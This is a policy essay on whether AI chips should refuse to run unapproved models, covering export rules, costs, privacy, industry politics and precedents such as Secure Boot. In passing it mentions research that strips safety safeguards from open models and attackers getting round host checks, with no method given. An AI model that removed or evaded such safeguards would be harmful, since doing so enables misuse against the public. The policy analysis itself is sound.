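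For some work, customers no longer get better results by paying more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that open models gave the best value at low and middle prices on a test of difficult science questions, while closed models mostly achieved the highest accuracy. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) reported that open-weight models matched the strongest closed ones on 50 tasks in cyber threat intelligence, the analysis of attackers' methods. The open models needed more turns than the benchmark normally allows, but even at its usual limit the leading open and closed models were too close to separate. One of the open models that matched the closed ones, GLM-5.3-flash, did so for less than a tenth of the cost, so defenders who lost such a model would pay much more for the same work.

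### What hosts can do without new chips

Hosts already have several ways to limit misuse, and a chip-level check would improve some of them much more than others.

| Measure | Inference service | Machine host | What the chip would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted catalogue | Chooses every model | Can offer one, but customers can ignore it | Stops customers and rogue employees from loading other models |
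| Customer identification | Can check names, payments and ownership | The same | Nothing |
| Terms of use | Can forbid harmful requests | Can forbid harmful uses and unapproved models | Enforces the ban on unapproved models only |
| Abuse monitoring | Can screen prompts and answers | Sees traffic, power use and account activity | A record of which model ran, but not of what the user asked |
| Action on reports | Can remove a model or close an account | Can close an account | Withdraws a model from every participating host |

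Customer identification is probably the most useful of these against ordinary criminals, because it works whichever model they choose. It also helps investigators find someone who tricked an approved model. Criminals can use stolen identities or buy through a reseller. To address resale, a US Commerce Department proposal described in *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use* would require American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify their customers' identities.

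Abuse monitoring would also catch misuse that the chip can't. DeepSeek, for example, could have screened the prompts that the operator in Unit 42's case sent to its API. An inference service can start filtering requests immediately, unless it has promised customers not to read their data.

Under confidential computing, a company that rents out machines can't inspect the models its customers run, but the GPU still has to read the weights. The chip could therefore check the model and report only whether it passed. If the chip could recognise the model, the host could enforce its terms without seeing the customer's data.

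The chip's other main benefit is that outsiders could verify an inference service's promise to run only approved models, which they otherwise have to trust. With remote attestation, the chip could send a regulator a signed report of what it was running. If the chip also refused unapproved models, the regulator would have assurance between inspections too, because the host couldn't pass an inspection and switch to an unapproved model afterward.

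This proof has a gap, because a host with 10,000 GPUs could show reports for 9,000 of them and run any model it liked on the rest. The regulator would need a complete list of the host's chips, perhaps from the vendor's sales records, and occasional visits to check it.

Customers might also pay for proof of which model a host is running. A host can save money by advertising a model at 16 bits per weight but serving a 4-bit version, and customers could detect this from a signed report containing the model's hash. This gives honest hosts a commercial reason to adopt attestation, but they could sell that proof without making chips refuse unapproved models, and add refusal later.

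Refusal is harder to sell on its own. A machine host that enforced the check when its competitors didn't would lose abusive customers, which might spare it some police requests and complaints. It would also lose harmless customers with unapproved models, who could rent the same GPUs elsewhere. Some hosts signed the July 2026 letter on open weights, so they would be unlikely to volunteer for a strict allowlist.

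### The November 2026 rule on remote access

US law now requires some hosts to learn more about their customers, but the purpose is to enforce export controls. Chinese companies that couldn't import restricted American chips could rent them in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that its rules didn't cover cloud computing, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

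BIS narrowed that exception on 19 November 2026 with an "interim final" rule, which lets an agency skip much of the normal process, as CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) explains. The rule took effect on publication, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips to get a licence if they know the chips will go to certain overseas data centres. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is, if it provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. It also covers data centres that provide this much computing power to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these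 places.

A data centre's owner or operator also has to apply for a licence if the data centre starts serving such customers after it receives the chips. Data centres that served them before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk losing access to future exports. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. It separately requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of smuggling.

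Hosts therefore have to look beyond the name on an account. A customer in Singapore might belong to a holding company elsewhere, which might belong to a Chinese group. BIS expects data centres to investigate both direct and indirect ownership. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) had already required customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access for some chip exports to China. Morales (2026) reports in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that Nvidia has warned customers the new rule could expose them to lawsuits for serving Chinese clients.

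The licensing threshold is high for anyone who only wants to run a model. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), added up across a data centre or several linked ones. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 and the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Kimi K3 needs about 24 H100s, so a data centre could let Chinese customers run some 30 copies of it before needing a licence.

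The rule also ignores which model the customer runs, as three hypothetical customers of an overseas data centre show.

| Customer and workload | Remote-access rule | Model-approval check |
|---|---|---|
| A German company running Kimi K3 without safeguards on 24 H100s | No licence needed | Refuses the model |
| A Chinese company running an approved model on 5,000 H100s | Licence needed | Allows the model |
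| A Chinese company running Kimi K3 without safeguards on 24 H100s | No licence needed, unless other such customers push the total over the threshold | Refuses the model |

An earlier rule did cover some models. In its *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told hosts to treat a request for help with training a model as a warning sign if the customer was from a restricted country and the model's weights fell into a new export-control category. BIS never enforced that rule, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule formally abolishes the category. American policy has moved from controlling models through hosts towards controlling customers.

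The remote-access rule will probably help hosts trace who owns a large customer, but it does much less against a criminal who rents eight GPUs under a false name. A model-approval check would address a different part of the problem, which is what models customers run, and hosts would have to pay for it on top of the ownership checks.

### What different users would lose

Companies that fine-tune models on private data would have to submit the fine-tuned models to a certifier. A model can memorise parts of its training text, so a certifier with a bank's fine-tuned weights might be able to extract customer records from them. Running the tests inside a trusted execution environment would reduce this risk but make it harder for the certifier's staff to investigate a strange result.

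The check conflicts more fundamentally with safety research, because researchers often make dangerous models on purpose. *TamperBench* alone involved thousands of attempts to strip safeguards, and a good approval test should reject many of the resulting models. Most were small enough that a capability threshold could exempt them, but researchers also need to know whether attacks work on the largest models.

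A rule that covered only large models on rented machines would not affect most hobbyists. Those who adapt large models would probably have to stop, because someone who spends $20 on rented GPUs won't pay $500 to have the result approved.

Doctors, lawyers and other professionals who handle confidential files may need to show which version of a model produced an answer, and signed records would help. But some professionals also need a model that doesn't refuse their requests. A lawyer might want a summary of violent evidence, and a security tester might need working attack code. If the certifier required strong refusals, these users would have to ask for an exemption or do without.

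Governments that want independence from foreign technology companies would lose some of the independence that open weights now give them. A ministry can currently run a downloaded model on its own servers without anyone's permission. If its chips checked models for approval, it would depend on whoever decided which approvals the chips accepted. Even if the ministry set up its own approval body, the chip vendor would have to add that body's key to the firmware.

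Isolated networks, such as those in military bases and power stations, could use permanent approvals, because staff could bring in the approval on the same disk as the model. If approvals expired after 30 days, staff would have to make about 12 deliveries a year for each model, and missing one could stop the model from loading. One-year approvals would require only one delivery a year, but a withdrawn model could keep loading for up to a year.

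### A hospital that fine-tunes every week

Hospitals have good reasons to want open-weight models. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested nine models on decisions about cancer treatment. Two of the three models with the best performance for their cost, GLM-5 and GLM-5.1, were open-weight. A group of cautious open-weight models made serious errors in 4.2% to 7.7% of cases, but they were less decisive than the more aggressive closed models, which made serious errors in about 21%.

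Both GLM models are closely related to the highly capable GLM-5.2, so a sensible threshold could cover them. If it did, a hospital that used either model would need approvals.

Suppose the hospital runs such a model on a rented server with eight GPUs. Every Sunday night it fine-tunes the model on the week's notes, and the server's chips cannot run the new version until the certifier approves it. The hospital keeps using the last approved version while it waits. The table uses made-up fees and delays, and assumes the certifier can work on several versions at once.

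| Approval process | Delay | Fee per version | Age of the version in use | Fees per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 days | $0 | 0–7 days | $0 |
| Automated test | 2 days | $500 | 2–9 days | $26,000 |
| Test and human review | 10 days | $5,000 | 10–17 days | $260,000 |
| Full evaluation | 30 days | $50,000 | 30–37 days | $2.6 million |

If each GPU costs $2.50 an hour, the server costs about $175,000 a year. The automated test would add 15% to this, which a large hospital could probably afford. Human review would cost more than the server. Fine-tuning monthly instead would cut the cost of either check by more than three quarters. For most medical uses, a model a few weeks out of date would be nearly as good.

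Wrong refusals are harder to deal with. If the automated test wrongly flagged 5% of versions at random, the hospital would lose two or three updates a year. Each time, it would keep using the previous version until that was 16 days old. An appeal that took more than a week would be pointless, because a newer version would be ready first. But the errors might not be random. Notes about poisonings might cause the test to flag every version as a possible help to poisoners, and the hospital would be stuck with the last version that passed.

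Delays in approval would do the most harm when a version had a fault. Suppose doctors at a hospital noticed that its model was confusing two drugs. The hospital could return to an older approved version within minutes if that version didn't have the fault. Otherwise, it would have to switch the model off or keep using it with a warning until a corrected version gained approval. The scheme would need an emergency route for approving fixes, and attackers would try to use that route too.

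Letting the hospital sign its own versions might work better. An authority would check the hospital once and give it a signing key that worked only on its own chips. The hospital could then deploy each version immediately, keep a copy for inspection and take responsibility for any misuse. This would remove testing before use, so a dishonest employee could sign a model without safeguards and run it until somebody noticed. That risk seems acceptable for a hospital with known staff and a few servers, but much less so for a newly registered, anonymous company.

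### Privacy, censorship and concentrated power

The privacy objection is strongest if chips report what they run. A central record of every model each customer loaded would reveal which companies were developing new products and which activists or journalists used a particular tool. A local check avoids this, but it leaves investigators no central record to search after an attack and makes withdrawing an approval less reliable. Even with a local check, the certifier would still have access to fine-tuned weights.

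Censorship is a risk even if the chip reports nothing. An authority that could refuse a model for helping with cyberattacks could also refuse one for discussing a banned religion or a rival's version of history. Officials could block a model without openly banning it by leaving its application unanswered. Hosts can be pressured to drop a model today, but users can move it to another host or their own machine. A check in every chip would remove most of those alternatives, so the risk would grow as more chips included the check.

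A published capability threshold would help, because it would leave most models outside the authority's control. But it could also greatly reduce protection, because a threshold based on general capability would exempt most image generators used to make child sexual abuse material and small models that can carry out simple hacking. Governments could still act against those models through hosts, websites and the police.

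The scheme could also strengthen companies that are already powerful. Approval would cost about the same however much a model earns, so fees and delays would hurt small publishers most. If cheap open models disappeared as a result, developers of closed models would face less price competition. They would therefore have a financial interest in strict approval rules, whatever they thought about safety.

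Having several issuers would weaken any one company's or government's control. If one issuer rejected a model for political or commercial reasons, the publisher could apply to another. But the publisher of a dangerous model could do the same. Requiring approval from two of three issuers would make this harder, but two cooperating governments could then block a model.

Research exemptions would let approved laboratories run any model. Attackers would try to steal or borrow these exemptions, so each should be tied to particular chips. A thief would then need access to the laboratory's machines as well as its key. Even so, if 2,000 laboratories had exemptions and each had a 0.5% annual chance of serious abuse, there would be about 10 cases a year on average. Restricting exemptions to large institutions would reduce that number, but it would exclude independent researchers, who find many of the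 flaws that companies would prefer not to disclose.

Together, the concessions would remove much of the protection, though each seems reasonable by itself. Suppose that chips would refuse 80% of harmful jobs under the strictest rules. They would refuse only about 38% if the threshold exempted 30% of those jobs, lenient issuers approved 20% of the remainder, slow withdrawal let through 10% of what was left, and research exemptions let through 5% of the rest. If, as assumed earlier, 60% of misuse takes place on covered chips and half of refused users succeed elsewhere, the share of misuse prevented would fall from 24% to about 11%. These inputs are invented, but in this example the threshold weakens protection most, and it is also the concession that spares the most harmless users.

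## Whether companies and governments could agree on a common rule

An attacker turned away by one cloud host can rent from another, so a model-approval check is much more useful if most vendors and hosts adopt it. But each has a reason to leave the check to the others.

### Two vendors deciding whether to adopt

Suppose two equally large chip vendors each decide whether to build the check into their chips. The table shows what each would earn in a year, in invented units.

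| | B adopts | B declines |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts | A 95, B 95 | A 75, B 110 |
| A declines | A 110, B 75 | A 85, B 85 |

If B adopts, A earns 110 by declining and 95 by adopting. If B declines, A earns 85 by declining and 75 by adopting. Whatever B does, A earns more by declining, and the same is true for B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both decline and earn 85 each, even though they would earn 95 each if both adopted.

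These payoffs follow from a few assumptions. Each vendor starts with 100, and the check costs an adopter 5. If only one vendor adopts the check, it loses customers worth 15 to its rival. Misuse, perhaps through lawsuits and lost trust, costs each vendor 15 if neither adopts, 5 if only one does, and nothing if both do.

The least realistic of these assumptions is that vendors bear the cost of misuse, because victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack rarely receive compensation from the company that made the chip. If vendors bear none of the harm, each earns 100 if neither adopts and 95 if both do. They have nothing to gain from an agreement, so the pressure for one has to come from somebody else.

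The example also assumes a more effective check than the starting estimate used earlier, which was that the check would prevent 24% of the harm. At 24%, joint adoption would save each vendor 3.6 and cost each 5, so each would earn 83.6, less than if neither had adopted. With these numbers, the check has to prevent more than a third of the harm for vendors to gain from cooperating.

A government could change the outcome by fining vendors that left out the check. In the original example, a vendor gains at most 15 by leaving it out. If vendors bear none of the harm, the gain is 20, so a yearly fine above 20 would make adoption the better choice in both cases. But the government could fine only the vendors it could reach. If a foreign vendor without the check then took customers worth more than 10 from each of the other two, they would be worse off than with no rule.

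Vendors sometimes keep agreements without a law because they compete year after year. A vendor that dropped the check would gain 15 in the first year, then lose 10 every year once its rival dropped the check too. An agreement could therefore hold between two patient companies that can inspect each other's chips. However, competition authorities might object to rivals agreeing to limit their products, and the agreement fails if vendors don't bear the harm themselves.

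### The open-weights letter of July 2026

In July 2026, most of the American companies that would have to adopt a check took a public position on open-weight models. The trigger was Kimi K3, which came close to the performance of leading American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories that it accused of distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. Some officials reportedly wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

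Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* points out that the US had no detailed safety standards for its own models at the time.

The industry's answer was Nvidia's letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition and let organisations adapt models to their own needs. They concede that "open weights carry real and distinct risks" and that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse". But they think prohibition is the wrong response, because defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

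The list of signatories grew quickly. A longer version of the same letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has about 270 names, including the chip vendors AMD and Intel and the cloud hosts Amazon, Google and CoreWeave. OpenAI also signed, although it had recently joined Anthropic in warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Neither OpenAI nor Google had signed at first.

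Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, tighter controls on chip exports, and a crackdown on large-scale distillation.

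Amodei also disputed the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries, for example, that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while even the fastest defence would take years.

Amodei's argument against a ban applies less to a check at cloud hosts, because criminals can rent from legitimate cloud companies and a check there could stop some of them. He doesn't say how a government would keep people from running a model that failed its test after a foreign developer had published the weights. A chip-level check is one possible answer, though he doesn't propose it.

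Neither the letter nor Amodei's reply discusses chip-level refusal. The signatories would probably oppose a strict allowlist, since they value the freedom to modify a model and run it anywhere. Their view of a narrower rule is harder to guess. They accept "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", which might include a check that refused only a few models proven to be dangerous.

I don't read much more into the signatures, because signing required very little of the signatories and OpenAI signed so soon after its warnings. Employees also don't always share their company's position. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that Anthropic and more than 1,100 AI employees, some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, petitioned the US government that week for tools to "deliberately pace" frontier development.

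During the dispute, White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its own business. Any AI company that proposed the check would face the same accusation. A developer of closed models would profit from a rule that removed its cheapest competitors, so the accusation would be hard to answer even if the rule were a good one. A chip vendor or a government institute would be a more credible sponsor.

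### The Chip Security Act

Congress has come closer to agreeing on a rule for chips than on one for models. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) describes two measures that Bill Foster was planning in May. One would track exported AI chips, and the other would stop chips from booting if they weren't licensed under export controls. Reuters noted that the boot check would be more technically complex.

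Ten days later Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act with Foster as a cosponsor. The text in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025) requires location verification for exported chips but contains no boot check. It also directs the Commerce Department to study "workload verification methods", which is the closest the bill comes to a model-approval check, and to study ways to modify illegally acquired chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* treats such modifications as a possible route to a kill switch.

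Location verification times a chip's reply to a signal from a server at a known place. The chip signs the reply with its built-in key, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 600 km away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer.

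Chip location verification would be cheap to introduce. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that the firmware update would cost under $1 million. The scheme would also need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

Even so, the bill became less strict as it moved through Congress. The table compares the original with the version Huizenga submitted in June 2026 for the annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

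| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What exported chips need | Location verification | Some way to verify that nobody has diverted them, such as audits, signed statements or location signals |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Workload verification | Commerce must study it | Not mentioned |
| Kill switches | Not mentioned | Nothing in the text directs Commerce to require them |
| Waiver | None | Possible if the rule places an undue burden on US competitiveness |

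The June text of the Chip Security Act says only that the section doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch, which would not stop a vendor from adding one voluntarily. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* overstates this when it says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

The waiver deals with the foreign vendor in the earlier example by letting Commerce suspend the rule if foreign chips without such security became plentiful enough to threaten American vendors, existing export powers hadn't solved the problem, and the rule no longer served national security. A model-approval law would probably need a similar clause to pass, which would give vendors a reason to argue every year that Huawei had become good enough to trigger the waiver.

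The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, but sources differ on how it voted. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. American Compass, a conservative think tank, and the copy of the congressional record in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* both give the result as 42–0. The recorded vote is probably right, though both accounts could be if the committee took a voice vote first and recorded the names later. Neither account reports any votes against the bill.

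The Chip Security Act's later progress depended on the defence bill, which Congress passes nearly every year. In July the Act was reportedly part of a package of changes to the Senate's version (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026), but Senate Democrats were blocking debate on the defence bill because of its cost and the war with Iran. In mid-November the Act was still one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's version (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). It had not become law by 18 November, when Rehman (2026) wrote in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that negotiations were continuing and the final text was due in December.

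Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out a practical weakness in the committee's version, which allows "periodic" inspections. A data centre that knows the date of an inspection can move the evidence first. Inspections of hosts under a model-approval scheme would have the same weakness unless they were unannounced.

The Act would solve the two-vendor problem for chip tracking because it would apply to both Nvidia and AMD. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government would need only ten extra staff and $12 million through 2031. Despite this low cost and unanimous support in committee, the bill had spent 18 months in Congress, against opposition from industry groups. A model-approval check would cost far more and restrict many more customers.

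It would also lack the motive that unites the two parties, the race with China. At the December hearing, committee chairman Tim Scott said that race was not "some esoteric debate about open or closed systems", according to the transcript published by Hendrix. The June text reflects the same priorities, covering exported chips but not those in the United States, where a check on cloud hosts would have to begin.

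Pressure from Congress can work even before a law passes. On 1 December, two days before Huang testified, Nvidia said it would require non-American "neoclouds", smaller hosts that specialise in AI chips, to use its previously optional Fleet Intelligence software, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Nvidia evidently thinks it can impose a condition on some customers without losing them to AMD, at least while chips are scarce. But the condition concerns where a chip is, not which models it runs.

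### Four industries that built in refusal

Manufacturers in other industries have agreed to make products that refuse certain jobs. Four cases are close enough to be useful.

| Case | Who paid | Who gained | How clear the forbidden object was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote detection | Central banks developed it; manufacturers added it | Central banks and the public | Very clear: the banks print the marks themselves |
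| HDCP copy protection | Device makers, and so their customers | Film studios | Clear: a screen has a valid key or it doesn't |
| UEFI Secure Boot | PC makers and Linux developers | Microsoft, and users whom it protects from malware | Clear: the software has a trusted signature or it doesn't |
| DNA synthesis screening | DNA manufacturers | The public | Unclear: harmful sequences can resemble harmless ones |

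Banknote detection is the least controversial example. Many banknotes carry a pattern of small circles, and colour copiers that detect it do not copy the note. A group of central banks also developed detection software and supplied it to makers of image editors, including Adobe, which built it into Photoshop in 2003. Hardly anyone has an honest need for a perfect copy of a banknote, so manufacturers risked few sales.

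Banknote-detection software has held up reasonably well against casual copying. But anyone can use GIMP, a free image editor without the software, and counterfeiters still make plenty of fake notes on ordinary printers. Central banks can tolerate this because one fake note does limited damage, and because they also protect notes with features that a printer can't reproduce, such as watermarks.

HDCP encrypts video between a player and a screen. If the screen lacks a valid key, the player sends a lower-quality picture or none. Intel developed the system to benefit film studios. Device makers accepted it because they couldn't otherwise get licences to play protected formats such as Blu-ray, so the studios didn't need to persuade anyone that copy protection was good for customers.

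HDCP's cryptography failed. In 2001 researchers showed that the keys from about 40 devices would be enough to work out the master key, and in 2010 somebody published it. The industry moved to a new version and kept the licensing system, which still keeps most mainstream products compliant. The system didn't stop piracy, because one person with an unprotected copy of a film can share it with everyone, and the same is true of an open-weight model.

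Secure Boot is the closest technical match for an allowlist. When it is on, a PC's firmware starts an operating system only if that system has a trusted signature. PC makers adopted Secure Boot because Microsoft made it a condition of certification for Windows 8 in 2012. Linux developers feared it would lock them out. Microsoft agreed to sign a small program that starts Linux, and its rules for ordinary PCs required makers to let owners turn the check off. If owners had not had that option, the resistance would probably have been much stronger.

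Secure Boot also shows how hard revocation can be. In 2023 security researchers described BlackLotus, malware that got past Secure Boot by using an old Windows component with a known flaw. Microsoft had fixed the flaw a year earlier, but the old component still had a valid signature, and revoking it risked leaving many computers unable to start. An authority that wanted to withdraw approval from a popular model would likewise have to choose between leaving it approved and disrupting the systems that depend on it.

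DNA screening comes closest in purpose to a model-approval check. Companies that make DNA to order compare each request with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check the customer's identity. Several of the largest agreed on common standards in 2009 through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. They pay for screening that benefits everyone, and sometimes lose orders because of it.

That arrangement has gaps, because some companies never joined and customers can disguise a sequence by splitting it into pieces. When researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, 36 of 38 suppliers sent them. Laboratories can also buy machines that make short pieces of DNA on site, just as someone refused by a cloud host can buy a GPU.

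### What an agreement on AI would need

Bargaining power explains a lot about these cases. Film studios and Microsoft each controlled something manufacturers needed, so refusal spread quickly even though customers disliked it. Central banks had less power, but they asked for very little and did much of the work themselves. The DNA companies acted mostly out of their own sense of responsibility, and their system is the least complete.

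Nobody currently plays Microsoft's role for a model-approval check. The developers of open-weight models can't withhold them from chips that lack the check, because the weights are already public. A developer of closed models could refuse to rent servers from hosts whose chips lack the check, but this would do little to make its own models safer. The US government has the most leverage, through export licences and its own purchases, but has so far used both for other purposes.

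Devices must also be able to identify the forbidden object with few mistakes. A signed release from a known developer is about as easy to identify as a banknote. Derivatives are harder to identify reliably, and the tests that might separate harmful ones from harmless ones would block many honest customers. So companies could probably agree on how to sign models long before they agreed on which models to refuse. Nvidia and Google already work together on model signing.

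A common rule must either burden ordinary customers little or let them opt out. A capability threshold would spare most of them, and letting owners turn off the model-approval check would spare the rest. But an attacker who owns a chip would turn the check off too. Secure Boot can have an off switch because it protects the owner, whereas a model-approval check at a cloud host works only if the host, not the customer, controls the switch. This suggests an agreement among hosts, with vendors supplying the feature.

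The parties also have to be able to tolerate the agreement's failures. An agreement meant to stop casual criminals could still succeed if a tenth of them got through. If the aim is to prevent a single catastrophic attack, the parties would be paying for a safeguard that the most determined attackers can avoid, and some would reasonably question whether it was worthwhile.

The most plausible agreement would therefore be narrow. Large American hosts would refuse a short list of highly capable models that had failed a government test, along with any copies they could recognise. A law would have to bind all of them, or customers would move to whichever host stayed out. Such an agreement might be compatible with the July letter, and mandatory testing of the kind Amodei wants would be harder to ignore, but the agreement would not cover hosts abroad.

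### China's part

China matters because its companies publish many of the most capable open-weight models and also make chips that can run them. If only American vendors adopted the check, Huawei could sell chips without it. Huawei can't currently supply the whole world, but an attacker needs only one host with a few dozen suitable chips.

The Chinese government would find it very hard to accept an American authority approving models. Moonshot AI would need a foreign government's permission before customers could run its models on the most widely used chips. Even if the tests were fair, Chinese companies would have good reason to doubt it, because the US government had been considering sanctions and a ban only months earlier.

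Each country could keep control of its own approvals instead. China already makes companies register public chatbots with a regulator, so it wouldn't object to the principle of official approval. But its regulators also care about political content, so the two governments couldn't share a general definition of a safe model. They might agree on a short list of models that had failed a test for one specific danger. Each would sign the list with its own key and require hosts in its country to enforce it.

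The governments could check some of this without inspecting each other's data centres. They could put a harmless test model on the list, then have agents rent servers in the other country and try to load it. Any host that ran the model would be breaking the rule, so the test would catch commercial hosts that ignored the list. It wouldn't show whether hosts could recognise an altered model, and it wouldn't cover government data centres.

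Amodei says testing has to be global to be effective. He thinks China might cooperate on preventing AI-assisted biological weapons because it would be in its own interest. That seems right to me, since an engineered pandemic would be as dangerous to China as to anyone else. But refusal by cloud hosts would achieve least in biology, so the US and Chinese governments would do better to agree on testing before release and on keeping dangerous biology out of training data.

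The check would be more useful against large-scale cybercrime, where attackers need a lot of computing power. Both countries have victims to protect, and an agreement that covers only criminals might be possible. But Chinese state-affiliated groups already use open-weight models in attacks, and neither government is likely to accept a rule that might restrict its own hackers. Each could exempt its own agencies, but that would make it much harder for the other to tell a protected state operation from a host that was breaking the agreement.
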